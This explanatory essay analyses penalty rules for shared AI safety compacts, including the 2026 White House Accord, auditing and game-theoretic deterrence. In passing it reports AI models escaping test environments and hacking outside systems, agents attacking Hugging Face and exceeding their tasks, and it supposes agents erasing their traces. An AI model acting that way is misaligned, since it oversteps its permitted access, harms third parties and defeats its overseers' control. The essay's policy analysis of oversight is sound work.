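# Penalty rules for shared AI safety commitments: how they are designed, chosen and enforced

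## Shared safety commitments and the problem of broken promises

A shared AI safety commitment is a promise that several AI developers make together, such as to test their models for dangerous capabilities or to let outsiders inspect their safeguards. An agreement that contains such promises is a compact, whether or not a court could enforce it. Developers have a reason to make compacts because a company that spends months on safety work falls behind its rivals unless they do the same. But a company has the most to gain by quietly breaking the promise when its rivals are all keeping it. A penalty rule settles in advance what happens to a member that breaks its promise, but the best-known compacts in AI have no such rule.

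### The White House Accord

The most prominent compact is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the executives were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

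The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. An independent committee of the board of directors receives both reports and makes sure that someone fixes the faults. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards.

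Press accounts differ on how firmly the signatories bound themselves. In Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase, the companies "should" establish the four layers, while Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* uses "must". The passages that Republic World quotes from the document fall somewhere between the two. The signatories write that they believe the controls are critical, whether or not anyone requires them, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and that it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law. No law currently requires them. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating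 ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

None of these accounts reports a penalty for breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Both gaps would make any penalty hard to apply consistently, because two companies that behaved alike could receive opposite verdicts from auditors they chose themselves. The closest thing to a consequence is the board committee's duty to have faults repaired. This is not a penalty, because a company that skips a control for six months and then installs it keeps whatever it gained in that time.

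On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again and set dates. The White House now listed SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards.

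Dates are an improvement, since anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But neither report of the December statement mentions a consequence for missing a date, and the statement uses its weakest verb for the only milestone that concerns compliance. Under these terms, a signatory that ignored the Accord would risk bad press and perhaps make Congress more willing to legislate, but it would face no penalty agreed among the six companies.

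### Other promises without penalties

The Accord follows an older pattern. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen included every later signatory of the Accord except Nvidia. Those from outside the United States included Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China. On paper, the Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, goes further than the Accord in one respect. Each organisation promises to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them.

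The difficulty is that each organisation defines its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. A developer could therefore move the limit it had promised not to cross, publish its reasons, and still comply with the letter of the commitments. For accountability, the Seoul text relies on publication and on internal governance with matching roles and resources. The signatories accepted one hard deadline, to publish a safety framework by the next summit in France. The text contains no penalty for missing that deadline or breaking any other undertaking.

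The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies launched in July 2023, have a narrower agreement. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all member firms signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Experts and lawyers spent about a year defining its scope and legal protections. Sharing is voluntary, and the announcement mentions no sanction for a member that takes information but shares none.

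Even so, a sanction would be easy to add to this agreement. The information goes only to members, so the others could shut out a firm that failed to do its part. The benefits of most safety work can't be withheld in this way. If five developers train their models carefully and the sixth does not, the sixth still enjoys the calmer public and lighter regulation that result from the others' care.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a more ambitious proposal a few weeks before he signed the Accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up, and warned that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his view had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build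 their own successors and because agents from OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states, above all China, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports.

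Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Agreeing on a need is easier than acting on it, though, and Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support (a slowdown has already drawn an antitrust suit). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the evaluators had begun work and outlined possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

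Embedded evaluators make it more likely that a breach is discovered, which has to happen before anyone can punish it. But once they report that a company did not do what it claimed, someone still has to decide on the consequences. Under a voluntary compact without a penalty rule, the consequences depend on how customers, employees and politicians react.

### Why a promise that helps everyone may still fail

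A company can break a promise like these even if it believed in the promise and expects the other companies to keep theirs. Economists show why with the public goods game, in which each player gains by keeping their money, but the group gains if everyone contributes.

Take five developers with 20 units each. Each decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot, and every unit in the pot pays 0.3 units to each of the five, whoever put it there. The figure of 0.3 is the marginal return. A developer that contributes *c* units, when the pot holds *C* units in all, ends with

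20 − *c* + 0.3 × *C*.

If nobody contributes, each ends with the 20 it started with, but if all five contribute everything, the pot holds 100 and each receives 30. All five are then better off, so they would gladly sign an agreement to contribute everything. If four keep their word and the fifth contributes nothing, the pot holds 80 and each of the five receives 24. The fifth also keeps its original 20, so it ends with 44. This is called free-riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing less.

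The same comparison comes out the same way whatever the others do.

| How many of the other four contribute | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | 26 |
| 2 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 | 24 | 38 |
| 4 | 30 | 44 |

The gap is 14 in every row because a developer loses 0.7 on each of the 20 units it contributes, getting only 0.3 back. A developer that cares only about its own units therefore keeps everything, however much it trusts the other four. Yet each unit in the pot yields 1.5 units for the group, five times 0.3, and when one developer free-rides, it gains 14 while the others lose 24 in total. With five players, this conflict between individual and group interest exists for any marginal return between 0.2 and 1. Below 0.2, contributing reduces the group's total, and above 1, each developer would contribute out of self-interest.

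A promise made beforehand does not change the numbers in the table. It may still change behaviour if the players dislike breaking their word or care how the others fare, and how far real people do either is a question for experiments. The table shows only that the parties cannot rely on self-interest to hold an agreement together, even when they would all rather have the agreement than not.

One defection does not necessarily ruin the compact. The four remaining contributors still get 24 each, more than the 20 they would get without it. With two free-riders, the remaining three get 18 each, so they would have done better with no compact.

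The most serious reply is that developers meet more than once. Suppose that all five contribute until one breaches, and then all stop for good. A free-rider earns an extra 14 once but loses 10 in every later round, since it gets 20 instead of 30. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that it gives to each round relative to the one before. The later losses add up to 10*d*/(1 − *d*), which outweighs the gain of 14 if *d* is above 14/24, or about 0.58. Patient developers could thus keep a compact going with no written penalty. This works only if the others notice the breach before the next round and later rounds matter. A company that expects the next generation of models to decide who wins the market has little reason to care about later rounds. The threat is also clumsy, because carrying it out reduces the four loyal developers' payoffs from 30 to 20 as well.

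"Contributing" in this game stands for safety work and delay. Safety work is the staff and computing power that a developer puts into testing and safeguards instead of a stronger product. Delay includes holding back a finished model until the tests are complete. The pot yields fewer accidents, more public trust and time for research. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. If he is right, every developer would benefit from that time, including one that had done nothing to provide it.

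Amodei also gives a reason to think the trap is less severe than the table suggests. In the November essay he describes a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract recruits and customers, leading rivals to copy them. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice influenced their choice, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. In the terms of the game, the careful developer gets part of its outlay back privately. If it got back more than 0.7 per unit, the gap would vanish and no penalty would be needed. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own firm's hiring, and he grants that the race to the bottom is "very real". The effect is more plausible for cheap, visible practices than for an expensive delay of several months that few applicants hear about.

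The game leaves out much of the situation AI developers face. Its players are equal and see one another's contributions exactly, whereas AI developers differ in size and much of their safety work is hard to observe from outside. Each unit contributed in the game helps as much as the last, but real safeguards may be useless until they reach a certain standard and then be sufficient. The players don't compete for customers, and the temptation to cheat may well be larger among companies that do. The game also omits developers outside the compact and the public, who would bear most of the harm from a serious accident. Most importantly, 0.3 was chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured the real value for AI safety. The game helps explain the structure of the problem, but its figures don't estimate what any company would gain or lose.

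### The parts of a penalty rule

If the trouble is a gap of 14 units, the parties can agree to close it. A collective sanction rule is a rule that they choose jointly, that binds them, and that fixes which conduct they punish, how heavily and by whom. To write one they have to make five choices:

1. The conduct. They might punish any contribution below 20 units, or in real life a missed audit or the release of a model above an agreed risk threshold.
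2. The size of the penalty, which may be a flat sum or may grow with the breach.
3. Its form: a fine, for instance, or the loss of shared information, or expulsion.
4. The enforcer, who may be the members themselves, a body they set up, or a government.
5. The membership, meaning whom the rule binds and how a party joins or leaves.

Suppose the five developers agree that anyone who contributes less than 20 pays one unit for each unit held back, that the bank holding the pot collects the money automatically, and that the rule binds all five. The lone free-rider now ends with 44 − 20 = 24, less than the 30 it would have had by keeping its promise. The penalty makes keeping the promise the better choice without changing the developers' motives.

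The Accord has only some of the elements on this list. It has a definite membership and outlines the required conduct. But each company's own board committee is the only enforcer, and the signatories have not specified the size or form of any penalty.

The word "collective" refers to how the parties choose the rule, not to whom it punishes. A group-wide penalty is one that falls on all members because of one member's breach or a bad outcome that they share. The parties may write one into their rule, but an outsider may also impose one without asking them, as a government would if it responded to one company's accident with a moratorium for the whole industry. If each of the five developers lost 15 units whenever the pot fell short of 100, a lone free-rider would end with 29, one unit less than if it had contributed, so the penalty would just deter it. The four loyal developers would end with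 9 each, far worse than with no compact. Once one developer had defected, the rest would lose their 15 units whatever they did, and each would gain 14 by defecting too. A group-wide penalty therefore deters defection only while each member expects all the others to comply.

Penalties can be formal sanctions or peer sanctions. A formal sanction, such as the bank's automatic fine, is applied automatically or by a central body under a rule fixed in advance. A peer sanction is a penalty that one member chooses to impose on another, usually at some loss to itself. Suppose that after the contributions each of the four loyal developers may spend 2 units to take 6 from the free-rider. If all four do so, the free-rider drops from 44 to 20 and the punishers from 24 to 22. Three punishers would be enough, however, since the free-rider would be left with 26, less than the 30 it would have had by contributing.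 Each of the four would therefore prefer to let the other three punish, a temptation called second-order free-riding. Among AI developers, a peer sanction might be one firm's refusal to share threat information with a rival that had skipped its audit. The formal equivalent would be a fine that falls due as soon as the auditor reports the breach, whether or not any rival presses for it.

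## What counts as a breach and how it is found

A penalty works only if someone can tell who broke the commitment. In the game with five developers, the bank that holds the pot has an exact record of what each one put in, so it automatically fines every offender and nobody else. Real AI developers have no such bank, so before they can punish a breach, they need a duty whose violation can be observed and someone in a position to observe it.

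### Turning a vague clause into a duty

Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) reprints the Accord, whose first clause calls for "robust internal controls" to ensure, among other things, that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If a model under test reached the internet and broke into a stranger's server, the company could reply that its controls were robust and that no control is perfect. It could give the same reply after the tenth such incident. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, complains in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the document does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or propose a way to measure them.

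The clause on outside auditors is just as vague. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, takes it to mean that outside experts will work inside the companies and can blow the whistle, an idea he traces to the international inspectors who visit nuclear sites. But the clause only calls for a company to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, and a two-week visit once a year would arguably satisfy it. The document also doesn't name any auditors, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes.

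A testable version of the words about hacking might look like this:

> From 1 March 2027, the company shall test the hacking abilities of its frontier models only on networks that block every outside connection not on a written list. It shall log all connections, keep the logs for a year, and report any unlisted connection to the auditor within 72 hours. The auditor, a firm that the six signatories name in an annex, shall compare the logs with the list every quarter. Each unlisted connection that the company does not report in time is a breach.

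The wording is illustrative and its figures are arbitrary. But it includes a date, a measure (the number of unlisted connections that went unreported) and a named checker, so two people who disagree about other AI questions could read the same log and agree on whether the company had broken the rule.

The draft penalizes companies for failing to report an escape, but not for the escape itself. Sanger writes that virtually all the recent cases of misbehaving AI agents came to light after the fact, and Anthropic reported its own four cases. If each escape led to a fine, the company that searched its logs most thoroughly would pay the most, and companies could save money by not searching. However, under the draft a company could let its models escape every week and still comply as long as it reported each escape. The parties could address this by adding a yearly limit on escapes and fining any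 company that exceeds it, even if it reported them all.

Precise rules can leave gaps and go out of date. The draft covers tests of hacking ability but not models in ordinary use, and a network rule that makes sense in 2027 may be pointless a year later. Lawyers who write security agreements sometimes leave terms vague on purpose for this reason. *Common Causes of CFIUS Agreement Non Compliance and Enforcement Risk*, a guide from the consultancy Ankura, gives the example of measuring cybersecurity against an "industry standard", so that the company can pick a recognised standard that suits its operations. AI developers could keep their general clauses as a statement of purpose and attach penalties only to a list of testable duties, which they would revise at the regular meetings they have already promised to hold.

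### The test for foreign-investment agreements

The US government already has a test for promises it expects companies to keep. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can impose conditions on a foreign investment that threatens national security, but only if they are reasonably calculated to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a writer whose team negotiated such conditions for CFIUS, applies this test to the Accord. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers of control, and the article says any government lawyer would immediately strike both words as unfalsifiable. The companies use "will" only for their promise to meet regularly.

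The same test shows what the rewritten duty gains and what it still lacks.

| Criterion | The Accord on hacking | The rewritten duty |
|---|---|---|
| Effective: does compliance reduce the risk? | It depends on the controls each company chooses | Probably, but only during tests |
| Verifiable: can someone show whether the company complied? | No, because "robust" has no measure | Yes, if the logs are complete |
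| Monitorable: does someone keep checking? | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | A jointly named auditor, every quarter |
| Enforceable: does a breach have a consequence? | No | Only once the parties add a penalty |

The December 2026 milestones that CNA reported are easy to verify but largely ineffective, because a company can hire its auditor by the deadline and then show the auditor very little.

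Vague commitments are also harder to enforce under existing law. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, was asked how anyone could enforce the Accord. He named the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which can treat a company's failure to honour a public commitment as a deceptive practice. But the agency would have to show that the company had broken its promise, which is much easier if a promised log is missing than if a control was not "robust" enough.

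Good drafting does not guarantee enforcement, as the investment committee's record shows. The law authorizes the committee to impose monetary penalties on companies that violate their agreements, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. Yet GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the committee had no documented process for deciding when to act, and officials said this had made it hard to respond to certain violations. Oversight also requires staff. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the Treasury's staff for the whole programme grew from 88 full-time posts in fiscal 2023 to 122 the next year, and asks whether companies will keep to their agreements if inspections decline. A compact among six developers would involve far fewer agreements, though each would be harder to inspect.

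### Missed breaches and false accusations

Any detector, whether an auditor, a rival or a piece of software, can miss a breach (a false negative) or accuse a member that complied (a false positive).

False accusations can outnumber correct ones even when an auditor is fairly accurate. Suppose an auditor checks 100 duties, 10 of which companies have broken. It catches 8 of the 10 breaches, but it also wrongly reports a breach for one in ten of the 90 duties that companies kept, which makes 9 false accusations. More than half of its 17 accusations are wrong because compliance is much more common than breach.

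The parties could require a second auditor to confirm every accusation. If this auditor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, false accusations fall from 9 to 0.9 on average, but the number of breaches caught also falls, from 8 to 6.4. Independence is doubtful, though, because two auditors who read the same doctored log will both be fooled.

Whether a false accusation or a missed breach is worse depends on the duty and the penalty. If the penalty is expulsion, a false accusation could cause the compact to collapse. If the breach is the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, missing it could be far worse than fining a careful company by mistake. Both errors weaken deterrence because they narrow the gap between the penalties that offenders and compliant members can expect, so they affect how large a penalty must be.

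### What outside auditors could see

How often an auditor errs depends mostly on what the company lets it see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors need access to the inner workings of models, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and the staff. Much of this would help an auditor judge whether a company has kept a promise. Records of computing power could show that a company kept training a model during an agreed pause, and interviews could show that managers had overruled the safety team.

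Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the next level, auditors use more confidential information and assess the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

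Today's audits are better at catching carelessness than fraud. A competent auditor would probably discover that a company forgot to test a model, but might be deceived if the company kept a second set of records. A heavy penalty gives more companies a reason to attempt that kind of fraud.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change the model and the software around it and users change their behaviour. They propose automatic monitoring of whatever changes fast, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and periodic deep assessments of matters that change more slowly, such as governance. By this standard, the quarterly check in the rewritten duty is too infrequent, and the auditor would do better to use software that compares the logs with the list every day.

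A company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, Congressman Ro Khanna would go further and have auditors report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Elon Musk described the signatories' regular meetings as "generally grading each other's homework". Rivals understand the subject and are less likely than a company's own staff to overlook a fault. But they gain when a competitor has to stop work, so they may find faults that aren't there. The obvious protection is to give each company a structured chance to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

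Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that evaluate AI systems and would presumably get more work if companies adopted their proposal. That is a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm, but it makes them more credible when they admit that the best audits aren't yet possible.

### What hardware could add

Auditors read records kept by the company, but some researchers would prefer records kept by the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a small security processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and restrict what it could do next. Developers might use it to show that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing their code to rivals. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) also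 recommends faster development of verification technology for parties that distrust one another.

Such proof is worth little if a company can tamper with the chips or obtain others that lack the processor. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose oversight of factories, a registry of chips and data centres, and close inspection of a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors take a share *p* of all devices, and *n* devices are compromised, the probability that at least one compromised device ends up in the sample is

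1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one compromised device when 1,000 are compromised. The chance is 95 percent when 3,000 are compromised and less than 10 percent when 100 are. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every compromised device they examine.

Sampling protects well against large-scale cheating, such as secretly training a frontier model on thousands of altered chips, but poorly against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. They would add several other layers of defence, and they accept that small amounts of computing power would probably remain outside the system.

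Chips also can't show whether a board committee read a report or whether a manager ignored a warning. The proposal is mainly about agreements between countries, and no international body yet exists to set the standard or oversee the factories. For a compact that starts in 2026, hardware could at best be added to audits later. Aarne and Petrie also assume that someone will retaliate once the system detects a violation, so their proposal still needs the penalty that the Accord lacks.

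### Punishing on uncertain information

For their 2012 article *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, the economists Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner tested in the laboratory what happens when people punish one another on unreliable evidence. Groups of three played a public goods game for 50 rounds, and in each round a player contributed either everything or nothing. Some groups saw a correct record of these choices. In other groups, the record showed contributors as non-contributors 10 percent of the time but always showed non-contributors correctly.

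Ambrus and Greiner also varied the power to punish. Some groups had none. In others, each token a player spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, or six in a more severe version.

When the record was correct, more powerful punishment led to higher average earnings, even after subtracting what punishment cost both sides. When the record was faulty, groups with ordinary punishment earned less than groups that could not punish, and the loss persisted over the long run. Groups with severe punishment earned about as much as groups without any, because the gains from extra cooperation roughly offset the tokens that punishment destroyed.

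With a 10 percent error rate per player, the record wrongly shows at least one player as a free-rider in 27 percent of rounds in which all three contribute (1 − 0.9³).

Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni had found something similar in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010). Their players saw a signal of what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the treatment, the signal was always right, right nine times in ten or right only half the time. Players were still quite willing to punish when the signal was unreliable. When the noise was substantial, punishment failed to produce high contributions and left the groups poorer than they would have been without it.

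Among AI developers, the closest parallel to these experiments is a company that stops sharing threat information with a rival because of a rumour. If several companies did that, the experiments suggest that they could end up worse off than with no sanctions, even if most of the rumours were true. The results apply less directly to a compact that requires an auditor's finding and allows an appeal before any fine falls due, because the players in both experiments punished each other and could not investigate, hear the accused or wait for better evidence. In Ambrus and Greiner's game, the record also never showed a free-rider as a contributor, whereas an AI audit at today's level of access probably misses far more breaches than it wrongly reports.

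### When nobody knows who did it

Sometimes a harm is obvious but nobody can tell who caused it. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing area and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The public knows whose agents those were, but in a similar attack the agents could erase their traces and all six signatories might deny involvement. If the compact penalized only proven offenders, nobody would then be penalized, whereas a group-wide penalty would apply to all six.

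The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the underlying problem in his 1982 article *Moral Hazard in Teams*, which considers a team whose total output everyone can measure but whose members' individual efforts nobody can see. Each member bears the whole burden of its own effort, so it will make the right amount of effort only if it also receives the whole value that effort adds. Let *x* be the output and *s*ᵢ(*x*) the amount that member *i* receives. For every member to have the right incentive, each *s*ᵢ must rise by 1 when *x* rises by 1. But if the members divide exactly what they produce, the amounts they receive can rise by only 1 in total, so some members will do too little.

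Holmström's solution is to let the team lose money when it misses its target. Each of the five developers pays a penalty of 15 units whenever the pot falls short of 100, so together they pay 75. That money has to leave the group, because if the bank returned it in equal parts, each developer would get its 15 back and there would be no penalty.

But whoever receives the money then gains when the team fails, a problem that Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal described in 1984. In the example, a lone free-rider loses only 1 unit by defecting, so a bribe of 2 would be enough to tempt it, and an outsider who stood to collect 75 would have good reason to pay that. AI developers would be unwise to send the money to the auditor, or to any agency whose budget depended on it. A fund for victims of AI accidents would be safer.

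A flat penalty of this kind also stops working once one member has defected, because the others then pay no matter what they do. Kathleen Segerson's 1988 article *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* offers a remedy, designed for pollution that reaches a lake or river from many farms, where a regulator can measure the pollution in the water but not what each farm released. Each polluter pays a charge that grows with the total pollution above a target, and may receive a payment when the total is below it. A farm that pollutes a little less therefore reduces its own bill whatever its neighbours do.

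Suppose each developer in the game pays 0.8 for every unit missing from the pot. A developer that withholds a unit keeps 1 but loses 0.3 in returns and 0.8 in charges, so it is 0.1 worse off, however many others defect. But the burden on loyal members can be very heavy. With one free-rider, the free-rider ends with 28 and the four loyal developers end with 8 each. With two free-riders, the three loyal developers end with −14 each.

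Segerson's charge would be hard to apply to AI because it needs a quantity that someone can measure continuously, such as the concentration of a chemical. Serious AI accidents are rare and differ greatly from one another. American nuclear insurance is a closer model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators of large reactors carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes a retrospective premium, which is a payment due after the event. Each operator owes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor.

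Nuclear operators thus have a financial stake in the safety of plants they don't own or run. But the arrangement is meant to compensate victims, and everyone would know which reactor had failed. It also limits the industry's total liability, which helps explain why operators accept it. No operator has ever had to pay the premium (private insurance covered the claims from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979), so there is no direct evidence of how it affects behaviour after an accident.

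The obvious objection to all these schemes is that they punish the innocent. The four loyal developers in the game are penalized even though they may have had no way to prevent the defection. A careful company might reasonably refuse to join. It might also become less careful if it expected to be penalized for others' accidents anyway.

Defenders can reply that the members accepted the risk in advance, as people do when they join a mutual insurance scheme. They can add that competitors are often better placed than an outsider to notice when one of them is neglecting safety, and that shared liability gives them a reason to look and speak up. Consent is a good answer when the companies wrote the rule themselves, but it doesn't justify a moratorium that a government imposes on all of them after one company's accident. The second argument assumes that rivals can see enough of each other's work,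 which is doubtful because of trade secrets.

A compromise is to let members clear themselves. After an attack of unknown origin, any company that could show from complete logs that its agents were elsewhere would owe nothing, and the rest would share the penalty. If five of the six companies cleared themselves, the sixth would bear the group-wide penalty alone. This would give companies a reason to keep good records before anything went wrong. A company that forged its logs could still escape the penalty while an honest company with poor records paid, so the auditor would have to secure the logs in advance.

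## How large a penalty must be and what form it can take

A penalty deters a self-interested member only if the member expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains from the breach. Nobody knows how much an AI company would gain from a breach, but in the game with five developers, the payoffs show the exact gain.

### The deterrence threshold

A developer gains 0.7 from each unit it holds back, since the pot would have returned only 0.3. It does best to hold back everything if the expected penalty is below 0.7 per unit, and to contribute everything if the penalty is above that. This 0.7 is the deterrence threshold, the smallest expected penalty per unit that makes keeping the commitment better for the developer than breaking it. For any marginal return α, the threshold is 1 − α.

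Putterman, Tyran and Kamei (2010), in *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, ran an experiment with the same group size, starting sum and marginal return. Their penalty has two settings. The exemption level *b* is the contribution at or above which a player pays no penalty, and the maximum fine *a* is what a player pays for contributing nothing. Between the two, the fine falls in a straight line, so a player who contributes *c* units, fewer than *b*, pays

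*a* × (*b* − *c*)/*b*.

Each unit by which a contribution falls short of the exemption level therefore costs *a*/*b*. If the exemption level is 20, meaning only a full contribution is exempt, *a*/20 must exceed 0.7, so the maximum fine must exceed 14.

If the maximum fine is 13, each unit held back adds 0.65 to a developer's fine but gains it 0.7, so a purely self-interested developer holds back all 20, as it would with no rule. If all five do this, each keeps 20, pays 13 and ends with 7. If the maximum fine is 15, each unit held back adds 0.75 to the fine, which is more than the gain, so all five contribute everything, nobody pays a fine, and each ends with 30. Among self-interested developers, a fine slightly below the threshold is worse than no fine, because they still break the rule and also pay the fine.

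The exemption level matters as much as the fine. Once a developer has contributed enough to be exempt, each further unit lowers its payoff by 0.7 and avoids no further fine, so it contributes no more.

| Exemption level | The maximum fine must exceed | Each developer then ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 25 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 14 | 30 |

If the exemption level is 5, a developer can contribute 5 of its 20 units and keep the other 15 without breaking any rule. Raising the maximum fine to 100 would change nothing, because everyone would still contribute 5. Similarly, a severe penalty for AI companies whose models fail a test would have no effect if every model passed. If each of the Accord's signatories writes its own minimum internal standards, it in effect chooses its own exemption level, and a penalty for falling short would achieve little.

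The students in the experiment behaved roughly as the threshold predicts. They contributed more when the penalty per unit or the exemption level was higher. Knowing whether the penalty had reached 0.7 per unit predicted their contributions at least as well as knowing its exact size. Putterman and his colleagues call this analysis provisional because the groups chose their own penalties by vote, and groups that chose heavy ones may have differed in other ways that affected their contributions.

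People who are not purely self-interested may respond to a fine below the threshold, though not always as intended. *A Fine Is a Price*, a 2000 article by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reported that more parents collected their children late after several day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for lateness. They kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt some obligation to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. A compact that charged a frontier developer a million dollars for skipping a test might have the same effect, although companies are more used than parents to weighing a fine against a profit.

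### Detection and wrongful fines

The bank in the game catches every free-rider, but an auditor will miss some. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats breaking a rule as a gamble that a person takes if its expected utility is higher than that of the alternatives. Let *Y* be the offender's income from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the fine. The expected utility is then

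*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

To someone indifferent to risk, the gamble is worth *Y* − *pf*, so only the product of the probability *p* and the fine *f* matters. If the auditor catches half of all free-riders, the fine has to be 28, twice the gain of 14.

An auditor may also accuse a member that kept its promise. Let *q* be the probability that a free-rider has to pay the fine *F*, and *e* the probability that a compliant member has to pay it. When the other four contribute, a developer that also contributes can expect 30 − *eF*, and one that free-rides can expect 44 − *qF*. Contributing is at least as good if

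(*q* − *e*) × *F* ≥ 14.

With *q* at 0.5, the smallest sufficient fine and its effect on a compliant member are as follows.

| Chance of a wrongful fine | Fine needed | What a compliant member nets on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 26.5 |
| 0.2 | 46.7 | 20.7 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 16 |

If the auditor sometimes fines compliant members by mistake, the parties have to raise the fine to keep it a deterrent, and compliant members then lose more with each mistake. In the last row, the rule still deters free-riding, but a member that always keeps its promise nets 16, less than the 20 it earns without a compact, so a sensible company would refuse to sign.

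The average burden on a compliant member, *eF*, is 14/(*q*/*e* − 1). It depends only on the ratio of *q* to *e*, and it stays below the 10 units that the compact is worth to each member only if *q* is more than 2.4 times *e*. If the parties double both probabilities by doubling the number of audits, they can halve the fine, but the burden on compliant members stays the same. That burden falls only if the auditor gets better at telling violators from compliant members.

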